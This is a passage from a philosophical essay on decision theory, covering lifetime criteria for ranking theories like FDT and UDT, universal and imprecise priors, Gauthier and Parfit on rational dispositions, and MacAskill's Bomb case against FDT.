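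The lifetime criterion, as stated, makes no exception for unfair problems. Schwarz imagines an engineer who wants to build an agent that gets as much utility as possible over its lifetime. If someone in the agent's environment is going to punish users of FDT, the engineer would be wise to build an agent that doesn't use it. Suppose one life in a hundred includes a game with Newcomb's usual predictor, so that a one-boxing theory gains $9,790 per life on average. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 million fine for using that theory costs an average of $10,000 per life, more than the gain. An evaluator can refuse to count the fine, but her score is then the users' expected utility in the kinds of problem she has approved, rather than their expected lifetime utility.

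### Lizard World

With a very broad prior that gives some probability to every world one can describe, one doesn't have to pick problems by hand. But strange worlds can then affect what agents do in ordinary ones. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an online essay, illustrates this with Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update on their evidence and then do whatever looks best. A user of UDT whose prior gives Lizard World a probability of 50% may therefore refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, even though she lives on Earth.

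Let e be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the lizards' reward for refusing. On Earth, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 from before the toss. A user of UDT refuses if

e × R > (1 − e) × $4,950.

If e is one half, any reward over $4,950 is enough. If e is one in a million, the reward has to exceed about $4.95 billion, but a broad prior can include lizards who are that generous. Finding herself on Earth makes no difference to her. When people say UDT recommends paying, they assume nothing else in the prior interferes.

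A commenter on the essay asks whether this problem is special to UDT. A person who updates might also avoid apples all her life because she believes in a god who rewards people for this after death. The author replies that evidence can lower her probability for such a god. In UDT only the prior probability matters, so evidence can't reduce the lizards' influence. The author doesn't expect a preference for simple hypotheses to remove the lizards either, although a limit on how good any outcome can be would weaken their influence.

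The essay proposes two conditions that would let agents learn while keeping some of UDT's advantages. P₀ is the agent's prior, and Pₙ is that prior updated on her first n observations.

- Under "Learning-UDT", for every n there must be a time after which all her decisions maximize expected utility according to Pₙ. Since this includes P₀, her later decisions must also be the ones that ordinary UDT recommends. A prior that gave the lizards too much influence would make this impossible.
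- Under "Eventual Learning", she follows UDT at each time t with a prior that she has updated up to some point, and that point keeps moving forward without limit. For example, on day 1,000 she might use everything she had observed by day 500.

The two conditions lead to different behavior from ordinary UDT if Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 over the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 in each week for which it predicted that she would pay. Ordinary UDT recommends paying forever. Under Eventual Learning, the agent stops once she has updated on the toss, although she can still pay when Omega tosses new coins. The author doesn't claim that rationality requires this, and an agent who updates this way might want to change herself into one who doesn't.

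Another suggestion is to treat the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose an agent has $500 and Omega will ask her for $100 five times on the same coin toss. Paying every time gives the highest expected wealth but leaves her with nothing if the coin landed tails. One standard model of bargaining picks the option that gives the highest product of her final wealth in the two worlds. Here that option is paying twice, which leaves her with $20,500 after heads and $300 after tails. A bargain of this kind might also limit what the lizards can demand, but the author presents it only as a rough idea.

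### Priors that depend on a programming language

A universal prior gives some weight to every world that a computer program could generate, and more weight to those with shorter programs. Many people hope that a general rule like this could supply a broad prior without anyone having to choose the probabilities. But the length of a program, and therefore the weight of the world it generates, depends on the reference machine, the idealized computer that runs the program.

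For prediction, the choice of machine matters little in the long run. Changing it alters the limit on the number of mistakes by no more than a fixed amount. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that nothing similar holds for choice. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior and takes whichever actions have the highest expected reward. One measure of how good a policy is, known as Legg-Hutter intelligence, has the same form as the score for ex ante optimality:

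Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) × V(ν, π).

Here w(ν) is the prior weight of an environment ν, and V(ν, π) is the expected reward, between 0 and 1, of following the policy π there. By definition, AIXI gets the highest possible score if the evaluator uses the same reference machine as AIXI does.

Leike and Hutter then construct what they call a dogmatic prior. They start with any policy that a computer could carry out, however foolish, and give most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy but gives zero reward forever after its first departure. The other environments share the remaining weight. With one choice of numbers, the agent is about 99% confident that departing from the policy means permanent zero reward, so departing is worth at most 0.0099. It keeps to the policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It never discovers its mistake,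 because environments with and without this penalty look identical to an agent that always follows the policy.

If an agent earns a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can keep it following a policy that gets only a third of them right, although guessing at random would get half. The same construction lets an evaluator produce almost any ranking she likes. Any policy that a computer could carry out, including doing nothing, gets very nearly the highest score under some universal prior. Any version of AIXI scores close to 0 under some other universal prior, while the best policy scores close to 1.

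The evaluator can't avoid depending on the prior by dropping the weights and rejecting only policies that some rival equals in every environment and beats in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that this test rejects no policies, because for any policy and any rival, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival from a point where they differ. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes another bad prior, which stops a version of AIXI with limited computing power from acting at all.

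These results are about policies in environments that respond only to what an agent has actually done. They still matter for scoring decision theories because the evaluator scores a theory by what its users do. Leike and Hutter consider the machines behind their bad priors unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that the machine need few extra bits to imitate a standard machine doesn't help much, because the one behind the 99% example needs at most seven, and someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

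The results show that bad universal priors exist, but not that a sensible person would have one. They are most worrying where a mistake can be permanent, as it is for Parfit's hitchhiker. Leike and Hutter note that in some environments where an agent can always recover, learning eventually leads it to do as well as possible if it cares enough about the distant future.

### The reply that an agent simply has a prior

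A defender of the lifetime criterion can answer that nobody needs a prior that is right for everyone, because an agent already has beliefs, and her prior is the most accurate description of the world she can give. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* attributes this argument to an imaginary critic. The critic adds that if an agent compares sets of beliefs by how well they would guide her later decisions, she will expect her own to do best.

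The essay replies that this holds only for alternatives Alice can write out in full. Alice may think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he knows more, even if she doesn't know what he believes. She may also be unsure which prior she should have, and expect to learn more about this later. If so, she has reason not to let her first guess govern everything she does afterwards.

The defender's reply gives each agent a definite ranking, but different agents may have different rankings. Suppose one agent is 60% confident that she will meet Newcomb's usual predictor and another is 40% confident, with the contrary predictor as the only alternative. The first expects a theory that always recommends one-boxing to beat one that always recommends two-boxing by $195,000. The second expects it to lose by $197,000. If the criterion requires only that an agent have a prior, neither has made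 a mistake. Nor has an agent with a dogmatic prior, who will favor whichever theory keeps her obedient.

The defender might add that the first woman is closer to the truth, because people more often reward those they expect to keep promises than those they expect to break them. This is plausible, but we know it from experience, and a prior is supposed to come before the evidence. If the evaluator uses experience, she has to decide how much of it to use. She needs to know what people are generally like without also knowing how Omega's coin landed, because someone who takes the toss as settled has no reason to pay. Eventual Learning separates these two kinds of evidence by their age. Oddly, this makes whether to pay Omega depend on how long ago the agent learned the result of the toss.

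## When no single prior can be justified

The reply that an agent simply has a prior assumes that she has exactly one. But most people have only a rough idea of how likely a stranger is to keep a promise, and it would be odd to insist that they choose a probability of 0.62 over 0.63. Some philosophers therefore represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions, an approach known as imprecise credences. The set contains every function that agrees with the judgments she is willing to make. If she thinks only that rain is more likely than not, the set contains every function that gives rain a probability above one half.

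*Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* (2022) gives two reasons for representing people's beliefs with a range of probability functions instead of one. People may not make detailed enough judgments to single out one function, or their evidence may be so sparse, vague or complex that singling one out would be irrational. If it would be irrational, an evaluator can't pick a convenient prior from the range, because her ranking of decision theories would then rest on a belief she isn't entitled to.

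### A counterfactual mugging with a range of priors

Suppose Omega's coin may be biased, and before the toss the agent can say only that the probability of heads, h, is somewhere between 0.005 and 0.5. The policy of paying on tails is worth

h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100 = h × $10,100 − $100,

which is −$49.50 if h is 0.005 and $4,950 if h is 0.5. Refusing is worth nothing. Paying is better if h is above 1/101 and worse if it is below, and the range includes values on both sides. The instruction to choose the policy with the highest expected utility no longer settles what to do, so the agent needs a further rule. (In the names below, Γ is the Greek letter gamma, a traditional symbol for the set of functions.)

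| Rule | What it says | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | Choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest | Refuse ($0 against −$49.50) |
| Minimax regret | Choose the option that can fall short of the best one by the least | Pay ($49.50 against $4,950) |
| Midpoint expected utility | Use the middle of the range | Pay ($2,450.25 against $0) |
| Γ-Hurwicz | Average each option's lowest and highest expected utility, using fixed weights | Pay if the highest gets a weight above about 1% |
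| Γ-maxi | Reject an option if another does better on its lowest or highest expected utility and no worse on the other | Either |
| Global dominance | Reject an option if its highest expected utility is below another's lowest | Either |
| E-admissibility | Reject an option unless it is best under at least one function | Either |
| Maximality | Reject an option if some other option is better under every function | Either |

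An agent who updates on tails avoids this difficulty, because paying at that point loses $100 whatever h was. Only someone who judges the policy from the prior has to choose among these rules.

The rules that do give a verdict depend heavily on the ends of the range. If the lower end were 0.01 instead of 0.005, paying would be worth at least $1, and Γ-maximin would recommend it. If the upper end were 0.014 instead of 0.5, paying could fall short by up to $49.50 and refusing by up to $41.40, so minimax regret would recommend refusing. An evaluator who can't justify a single prior may find it just as hard to justify the exact limits of a range.

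According to *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018), Γ-maximin usually selects one option even in complete ignorance. In the mugging, if the probability can be anything from 0 to 1, the worst-case expected value of paying is −$100, so the agent refuses. E-admissibility, maximality and global dominance permit fewer options as an agent's beliefs become more definite. This seems a more natural way to treat ignorance, but it leaves the most ignorant agents with the least guidance.

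E-admissibility and maximality can differ when there are three or more options. Suppose heads has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent can choose $4 in cash, a ticket that pays $10 on heads or a ticket that pays $10 on tails. Under every probability function, at least one of the tickets is worth $5 or more, so E-admissibility rejects the cash. Maximality permits it, because each ticket is worth only $3 under some function. Choosing a ticket by tossing a separate fair coin would be worth $5 under every function, which is a good reason to reject the cash. If random choices like this count as options, the two rules agree.

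Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that Γ-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all amount to maximizing expected utility when the set of probability functions has only one member. An agent with precise credences therefore can't learn from her own choices which of the three rules she should use when her credences are imprecise.

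### Which of these rules recommend themselves

An evaluator could try to narrow the list by asking whether each rule permits its own use, as ordinary expected utility theory does, but the first results were discouraging. In *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities*, the agent gives one of two states a probability between 0.3 and 0.4 and may face any choice among three options with whole-number payoffs up to some limit. If the agent judges rules by Γ-maximin, Γ-Hurwicz, Γ-maxi, global dominance, E-admissibility or maximality, they will prefer maximizing expected utility with a probability of 0.35 to using that same rule.

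Pettigrew reached similar conclusions in 2023 for choices between two options, with every payoff between 0 and 1 equally likely.

| Rule | Result in the 2023 draft |
|---|---|
| Midpoint expected utility | Recommends itself for every range |
| Global dominance | Fails for some ranges, such as 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Γ-maximin | Fails for the ranges he plotted, which start at 0, and for 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Γ-maxi | Fails for the same ranges as Γ-maximin |
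| E-admissibility and maximality | Fail for every range he plotted |

The midpoint rule passes because it is expected utility theory with one particular probability function. It is unpopular for the same reason, since anyone who uses it acts as if she had precise credences.

A simple example shows how Γ-maximin can fail. Suppose an agent's probability for heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone will offer her a ticket that costs $4.50 and pays $10 if it wins, and it is equally likely to be a ticket on heads or a ticket on tails. Either ticket could be worth as little as $4, so Γ-maximin tells her to decline whichever one she sees. But if she decides in advance to buy whichever ticket comes up, her expected profit is

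0.5 × (10h − 4.5) + 0.5 × (10(1 − h) − 4.5) = $0.50

under every function in her set. Γ-maximin therefore tells her to adopt the strategy of buying, although it will tell her not to buy when the offer comes. The ticket on heads looks bad only if h is low and the ticket on tails only if h is high, and h can't be both.

E-admissibility and maximality would permit her to buy or decline either ticket, so her expected profit depends on how she picks between buying and declining. In the 2022 calculations, she picks at random. To see why this matters, suppose instead that the ticket is always on heads and is equally likely to cost $4.50 or $5.50. The expected profit from each strategy is as follows.

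| Strategy | If h is 0.4 | If h is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy only at $4.50 | −$0.25 | $0.75 |
| Toss a separate coin to decide | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| Buy only at $5.50 | −$0.75 | $0.25 |
| Buy at either price | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Never buy | $0 | $0 |

Tossing a coin is 25 cents worse than buying only at the lower price, whatever h is, because someone who decides at random will sometimes pay $5.50 and sometimes turn down the same ticket at $4.50. Buying only at the higher price is worse still. A user of expected utility theory might follow any of the other three strategies, depending on which probability between 0.4 and 0.6 they use.

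In their 2025 paper, Pettigrew and colleagues prove that this pattern is general and revise the earlier verdicts. Γ-maximin still undermines itself for some expectations about which problems will come up. E-admissibility doesn't undermine itself in the same way, because it permits some of the strategies that comply with it. It rejects a strategy unless there is one probability function by which the agent is practically certain to maximize expected utility, whichever problem she faces. Maximality does the same if her credences about which problem she will face are precise and cover a wide enough variety of problems.

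Users of either rule therefore have to coordinate their choices across problems they may never meet. Pettigrew and colleagues suggest that such an agent should pick one function from her set and use it to plan all her choices. They ask how this would differ from a permissive version of expected utility theory, on which the evidence allows several precise credences and each person adopts one.

Before the toss, the policy of paying Omega is an ordinary gamble, so coordination matters there too. It would be inconsistent to pay if Omega's prize were $5,000 but refuse if it were $10,000, with the same coin. But someone who selects a probability of 0.3 for heads will pay when the prize is $10,000 and someone who selects 0.005 won't, even though both have coordinated their choices.

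### Rules that use no probabilities

In the 1950s, mathematicians and economists including Abraham Wald, John Milnor, Leonard Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow studied rules for people who know too little to assign any probabilities. Maximin ranks options by their worst outcomes, maximax by their best, and the Hurwicz criterion by a weighted average of the two. In counterfactual mugging, the worst outcome of paying is a loss of $100 and the best is a gain of $10,000. Users of maximin refuse, users of maximax pay, and users of the Hurwicz criterion pay if they give the best outcome a weight above 1/101.

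Pettigrew argues in the 2023 draft that maximin, maximax and the Hurwicz criterion all recommend themselves. An agent who might face any problem with payoffs between 0 and 1 might face one in which both options pay 0. Every decision theory therefore has the same worst outcome, so maximin permits its users to adopt any theory, including maximin. Maximax recommends itself because every theory also has the same best outcome, and the Hurwicz criterion recommends itself for both reasons.

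This is a very easy way to pass, since by the same reasoning maximin permits its users to adopt a theory that always requires the worse option. Pettigrew therefore considers a stricter version that also rules out an option if another is at least as good in every state and better in some. For example, it rules out a gamble that pays 0 or 0.5 when another pays 0 or 1 in the same states. He shows that the stricter version recommends itself too, and that similar versions of the other two rules would as well. The rules that pass the test still differ on whether to pay Omega.

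### Whether winning can settle the matter

The rules themselves need a justification, and Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue in *Winning isn't enough* that the rules' results can't provide one. They consider four things people might mean by saying that a way of forming beliefs or making decisions "wins".

One requirement for a decision theory is that its users never choose a plan when they are certain another would have been better. This doesn't settle which probabilities people should have, or even require precise ones. Under a rule that Clifton and DiGiovanni call Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent works out which complete plans her imprecise credences permit and picks one of them. She can avoid sure losses this way and still use Γ-maximin, regret or a moral principle to choose among the permitted plans.

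Winning might also mean doing as well as possible in the long run. Some learning methods come with mathematical guarantees that their users' results will approach the best possible as the users gather more data. But these guarantees apply only when people can observe the results that matter to them and can keep trying after a mistake. Clifton and DiGiovanni, who work on AI safety, want to know whether an intervention on an advanced AI system would lead to a catastrophe, and they have no direct observations of such outcomes to learn from.

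A more modest idea is to do what has worked before. Clifton and DiGiovanni answer that past success is a reason for confidence only if its causes are still at work. Going with one's gut may be a good way to judge people's characters and a bad way to pick stocks, and we can partly explain the difference. But we also need a reason to believe the explanation. If the reason is that our way of forming such beliefs has worked well in the past, we need to know why it will keep working.

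Finally, people may say that a theory wins if it gives the verdicts they already find plausible. For example, critics of imprecise credences often say that an approach must be wrong if it leaves us clueless about whether trying to do good does any good. Clifton and DiGiovanni don't see how this could be an argument for someone who judges acts by their consequences, since wanting guidance doesn't make the consequences any easier to foresee.

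They conclude that people have to rely partly on principles they accept for reasons other than performance. Their examples include treating symmetrical possibilities alike, preferring simpler hypotheses, giving more weight to hypotheses that fit the evidence, and deferring to people who know more. Another is having imprecise credences when the evidence and other principles don't determine precise ones. Someone who accepts the right combination can still say she is trying to win. She might mean, for instance, that she maximizes expected utility using a prior that favors simple hypotheses, updated on her evidence. But the principles, more than the aim of winning, then determine what she should do.

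They also leave much room for disagreement. An agent who knows nothing about Omega's coin might treat heads and tails alike, give each a probability of one half and pay. Another might decide that symmetry between two words is no evidence about how a coin is weighted, and keep a range of probabilities. Clifton and DiGiovanni favor suspending judgment when other principles run out, and accept that this may leave them clueless about the long-run effects of their actions. *A note against the maximality rule* explains that DiGiovanni has since proposed that people with imprecise credences use maximality.

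### Objections to this argument

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that performance justifies all the principles on the list, because we would drop any that kept leading us to false conclusions.

A good track record isn't enough by itself to justify principles such as favoring simple explanations. It is part of why we trust them, since few people would keep a principle that failed every time they could check it. But DiGiovanni and Clifton cite Yudkowsky's example of the hypothesis that favoring simple explanations works until October 8, 2007 and then stops working. On that date, this hypothesis fit all the evidence so far as well as the hypothesis that favoring simple explanations would keep working. We reject the first hypothesis because it is more complicated, but that reason assumes the principle we are trying to justify.

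Other critics doubt that precise beliefs are so easy to avoid. If an agent's plans never lead to a sure loss, her choices fit some precise set of probabilities. If she bets on everything as though heads had a probability of 0.3, it is hard to see what she adds by saying that her credence runs from 0.005 to 0.5. A defender can answer that the 0.3 only describes her behavior, and that she has no more reason to believe it than to believe 0.2. This answer is consistent, but it means that no one could tell from her behavior that her beliefs are imprecise.

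The most interesting objection is that people can be clueless about every act and still have good reason to prefer some plans. Suppose a gift of $1,000 to a certain charity has a value v, which could be anything from −10 to 10 depending on which function in her set a donor uses. She is about to read a short report that is equally likely to contain good or bad news about the charity. Good news would raise the value of each $1,000 by 1, and bad news would lower it by 1. If she gives $1,000 whatever the report says, her gift is worth v. If she gives $2,000 after good news and nothing after bad news, her plan is worth

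0.5 × 2 × (v + 1) = v + 1,

which is better by 1 under every function.

So imprecise credences can rule out more than they seem to when we look at one act at a time. The example still doesn't settle whether the donor should give at all, because v + 1 could be anything from −9 to 11. The plan's advantage also depends on good and bad news being equally likely. If she has only a range of probabilities for good news, the plan may no longer be better under every function.

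Agents who reconsider their plans at every step can also miss a certain gain. Suppose someone offers the woman whose probability for heads is between 0.4 and 0.6 a $4.50 ticket that pays $10 on heads, and then a $4.50 ticket that pays $10 on tails. Maximality permits her to decline each ticket when she sees it, but buying both would have made her $1 for certain. To avoid this, she has to reject plans that were worse from an earlier point of view, even when their next step looks permissible now. Like a user of UDT, she then has to decide how early that point of view should be.

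### When the coin is a digit of pi

Omega could use a mathematical fact in place of a coin, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even or odd. If the digit is even, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that she would pay $100 on learning that the digit was odd. If the digit is odd, Omega asks her for the $100. She works out the digit and finds that it is odd.

Unlike an ordinary coin, which could have come up heads, this digit could never have been even, so paying can look worthwhile only under a prior that leaves out some mathematics. One could take several views on how much it should leave out.

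- The prior could include all mathematical truths. An even digit then has a probability of 0, and the agent refuses. But nobody has a prior like this, and an agent who did would never need to calculate anything.
- It could include only what she knew before she worked out the digit. Five of the ten digits are even, so she might give an even digit a probability of one half, which makes paying worth $4,950. She would also have wanted to commit herself to paying at that point. However, someone who had memorized the digit years ago would refuse.
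- It could leave out even mathematics she has always known. The first digit of pi after the decimal point is 1, which is odd, and a sufficiently ignorant prior would have her pay if Omega used that digit. But the prior can't leave out everything, because she needs arithmetic to work out that paying is worth $4,950.

The middle view is the most natural, but it makes the right choice depend on when she learned a fact that was always true. The principles that Clifton and DiGiovanni list don't settle how ignorant she should be. One forbids credences of 0 and 1 in anything logically possible, but an even digit in that place isn't logically possible. Clifton and DiGiovanni also mention logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Its guarantees hold in the limit, so they don't determine which calculations she should ignore today.

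With only partial knowledge, the expected value of paying is again a range. Suppose she uses a calculator that is right 99.5% of the time, and it shows an odd digit. Her probability for an even digit was 0.5 before she used it and is 0.005 afterwards. If she can't justify using one of these probabilities over the other, that value can be anywhere from −$49.50 to $4,950.

### Whether a method can be silent here and sound elsewhere

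Greene's reply to the general worry is that the agent's credences match the real chances in his experiments. But if she has only a range of credences for heads, the experimenter doesn't know which chance to use, and the choice affects who wins. On average, payers gain $4,950 with a fair coin and lose $49.50 with a coin that lands heads once in 200 tosses.

Greene argues that being unable to set up an experiment for some problems shouldn't affect our verdicts on the others. He compares this to minimax regret, a rule someone might accept for choices where she has no probabilities but shouldn't insist on where she knows them. Some people think we can always get the missing probabilities by treating symmetrical possibilities alike, but Greene's argument doesn't depend on whether they are right.

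This is a good defense of Greene's own account, which compares theories one experiment at a time. It is less helpful for the lifetime criterion, which adds up the results of a whole life, because a single uncertain problem turns the total into a range. Sometimes the range doesn't affect which theory wins. Suppose each life has a 1% chance of including Newcomb's problem with the usual predictor and a 1% chance of including the mugging with the uncertain coin. A theory that recommends one-boxing and paying then beats one that recommends two-boxing and refusing by about $9,790 to $9,840 per life.

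But the evaluator may also be unsure about the predictors. If the usual predictor's share is anywhere from 40% to 60%, and all the others are contrary predictors who reward two-boxing, the same comparison ranges from a loss of about $1,970 per life to a gain of about $2,000.

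## Whether the best theory to have tells you what to do

Suppose an evaluator chooses a prior and a list of problems, and finds that one theory is the best to have. To conclude anything about what someone facing the two boxes in Newcomb's problem should do, she also needs the premise that it is rational to act on the theory that is best to have. Many causal decision theorists reject this premise. Before the prediction is made, they would pay for a pill that turned them into one-boxers, but they would still call one-boxing irrational.

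### Gauthier's case for the premise

Gauthier defended a version of this premise for nearly two decades. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument of *Morals by Agreement* in two steps. The first is that it is rational to acquire a disposition to treat similarly disposed people morally, because someone who has it gets the highest utility she practically can from dealing with them. The second, which is the disputed step, is that once she has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

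Gauthier supported that step in 1994 with the example of the farmer who is about to retire to Florida. She can sincerely assure her neighbor that she will return his help and later fail to return it, but she can't plan to do both, because a sincere assurance involves intending to keep it. The best plan she can choose is to give the assurance and keep it. Gauthier thinks this gives her a reason to help when the time comes, although helping then gains her nothing.

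A critic might say that a farmer who harvests alone has done as well as a rational person in her position can, and that it's no surprise if other kinds of people do better. Gauthier replies that being rational doesn't limit what someone can do the way being a poor liar does. A rational person can do anything she would do if she had sufficient reason. He concludes that if she acts successfully on her reasons and must still expect her life to go worse than it might have, we have misunderstood her reasons.

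The critic could also say that it is rational for the farmer to make herself irrational. She would benefit from convincing herself, falsely, that she will have good reason to return the help, because she could then give a sincere assurance. Gauthier remarks that this critic might be Derek Parfit.

### When a useful disposition leads to disaster

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines a man and a woman on a desert island who can't hide their intentions from each other. The man becomes disposed to carry out his threats and tries to enslave the woman by threatening to explode a bomb. Her only protection is to become someone who ignores threats, so she does. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut.

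Parfit distinguishes three versions of Gauthier's view, which have different implications for her.

| Version | It is rational to act on a disposition if | What the woman should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable bet | She acquired it because she reasonably believed it would make her life go better | Refuse, and die |
| Past benefit | She has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better | Hand over the coconut, unless the disposition has already done her more good than it will now cost her |
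| Present benefit | She has reason to believe that having it now makes her life go better | Hand over the coconut |

Gauthier began with the reasonable-bet version and accepted that she should refuse. He later moved to the past-benefit version, which is close to his 1994 rule that carrying out a plan must leave the agent better off than if she had made no commitment.

Parfit then changes the story so that the woman would have died some time ago if she hadn't learned to ignore threats, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The past-benefit version implies that she should refuse the coconut and die, because the disposition has benefited her more than it will now harm her. Parfit sees no reason for her to keep acting on it when doing so would kill her.

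The present-benefit version avoids this result, but it no longer supports keeping promises. The farmer benefits from being trustworthy when she asks for help. Once her neighbor has helped her, she gains nothing more from being trustworthy and has to do a day's work because of it. The hitchhiker is in the same position when she reaches the city.

In another of Parfit's cases, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats can't influence him. While drugged, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them. Gauthier answered that these acts are useful because they convince the robber that the man is insane. So Parfit supposes that the robber watched him take the drug and knows what it does. The acts then do only harm, but they come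 from a disposition that is good to have at that moment, so even the present-benefit version counts them as rational.

A defender of Gauthier could limit the view to ways of deliberating and deny that insanity is one. That is a fair answer to the robber case, but it doesn't help with the coconut case, because ignoring threats can easily be part of how someone deliberates.

### Useful theories and true theories

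Gauthier originally argued from the standard theory of self-interest, on which an act is rational if it is the best for the agent in expectation. That theory implies that people should believe Gauthier's theory instead, since they will do better if they believe it. He inferred that his theory was true. Parfit reports an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. The two theories contradict each other, so Gauthier's is false if the standard theory is true, and if the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies people should believe.

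The same objection applies to anyone who argues for FDT on the ground that users of CDT would want to replace it. That wish might show that something is wrong with CDT, but it couldn't show that the replacement is correct.

Gauthier later dropped the appeal to the standard theory and argued directly that people do better if they accept his. Parfit replies that this is the wrong kind of reason. A patient may recover faster if she believes that she will recover. She then has a reason to get herself to believe it, but no more evidence that it is true.

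Parfit also points out that the standard theory already recommends acquiring any disposition that would be good to have, so it disagrees with Gauthier's theory only about whether the resulting acts are rational. He allows that people who think an act irrational may find it harder to become disposed to do it, and may need drugs or hypnosis. If so, Gauthier's theory could be the better one to believe even if it is false.

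### Rules and acts in ethics

Consequentialists in moral philosophy have a similar dispute. Act consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Rule consequentialists evaluate sets of rules by their consequences and then judge acts by whether they follow the best rules. If breaking a promise would do slightly more good than keeping it, a rule consequentialist may still say that you should keep it.

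In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill distinguishes a standard for judging acts from a procedure for choosing them. In chess, the standard is checkmate, but players rely on advice such as "rooks are worth more than bishops" because thinking only about checkmate is a poor way to reach it. A player who sees that she can force checkmate by giving up a rook should still do so. Likewise, an act consequentialist can teach her children always to keep their promises without believing that keeping a promise is always right.

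A commenter on eliasschmied's newsletter thinks Newcomb's problem is another case where the rational algorithm to choose doesn't produce the rational act. In reply, eliasschmied says that defenders of FDT and UDT make a stranger claim, that the seemingly irrational act is the correct one. He agrees with them but thinks they haven't explained why.

Rule consequentialists can defend their theory by saying that it fits our moral convictions about promises better than act consequentialism does. Someone who relies on the lifetime criterion can't use this defense, because the criterion appeals only to how much utility people get. That makes it harder to explain why someone should follow the winning theory when she knows that departing from it would get her more utility.

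### Bomb

MacAskill's main example against FDT is an extreme case of this difficulty. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor makes a mistake only once in 10²⁴ cases. According to a note, she predicted that the agent would take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction, so her choice can't affect her reputation.

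Users of CDT and EDT pay the $100. Users of FDT take Left, because if their decision procedure recommends Left, the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb there.

To compare the two policies in advance, let D be the loss in dollars that would be as bad for the agent as burning to death, and suppose that the simulated agent also saw a bomb. The expected losses are

policy of taking Left: 10⁻²⁴ × D,

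policy of taking Right: $100.

Taking Left is the better policy if D is less than $100 × 10²⁴, or $10²⁶, which is about a trillion times the world's yearly economic output. If D is $10 billion, the policy's expected loss is a hundredth of a trillionth of a dollar. Someone who considers death infinitely bad will prefer to pay, but she would also have to refuse any amount of money for any other increase in her risk of death.

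The verdict also holds for less accurate predictors. If D is $10 million, taking Left is the better policy whenever the predictor errs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases.

MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If someone is certain what the world is like and what each option would give her, she should choose the option that gives her the most utility. The agent knows that Left means burning to death and Right means losing $100, so the principle requires her to take Right. One might object that nobody should be completely certain of anything about the world. MacAskill answers that people may be certain of their evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

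The principle also rules out less alarming choices, such as paying once the hitchhiker is in the city, or leaving the $1,000 behind when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and full. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay has already rejected the principle, but the consequences of rejecting it are much harder to accept in Bomb.

### What the simulated agent sees

A commenter on MacAskill's critique points out that the story doesn't say whether the simulated agent sees a bomb. If she sees that Left is empty, she will take it, so the predictor will leave out the bomb. A real agent who sees a bomb can then conclude that the predictor made a mistake, and UDT recommends taking Right and paying the $100. The agent's policy is to take Left if it is empty and Right if it isn't, which costs her $100 once in 10²⁴ cases.

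If the simulated agent does see a bomb, the real agent can't tell which of them she is. Someone who cares only about herself might reason that she should take Right, because Left will kill her if she is real, and if she is the simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses either one. UDT doesn't allow for this kind of selfishness, because its users evaluate whole histories of the world without marking one person in them as "me". The commenter considers this a problem if the theory is meant for people, who plausibly do care about themselves in this way.

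Another commenter replies that even a selfish person would want to bind herself, before opening her eyes, to taking Left. But that person could answer that she didn't bind herself, and the commenters agree that it would then be rational for her to take Right.

### Whether the two sides answer different questions

MacAskill suggests that much of the dispute comes from not saying what we are evaluating. He proposes applying expected utility to everything separately, so that the right act is the one with the highest expected utility, and likewise for the right character and anything else we evaluate. If we calculate expected utility as CDT does, it can be right to defect in a prisoner's dilemma and also right to be a person who cooperates, provided that others can tell what kind of person she is. On this view, an irrational act can come from a rational disposition without contradiction, because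 the two are evaluated separately.

MacAskill therefore finds it odd to compare FDT with CDT and EDT as rivals. He reads FDT as a theory about which decision procedure to use, whereas CDT and EDT evaluate acts. He also doubts that FDT is the best procedure. No human brain could do the calculations that any of these theories requires at every moment, and he is glad to rely on rough rules instead.

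This is a problem for the premise that it is rational to act on the best theory to have. If the best theory for a person is a set of rough rules, the premise implies that she should follow them even when she has correctly worked out that they are about to fail. A defender could consider only ideal agents who calculate without effort, as Greene does, but the best theory for those agents to have may not be the best one for this person to have.

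Schwarz draws a similar distinction in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and nothing like this will ever happen to her again. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers rarely bother people who refuse. Schwarz answers that she is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail isn't one of her options. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

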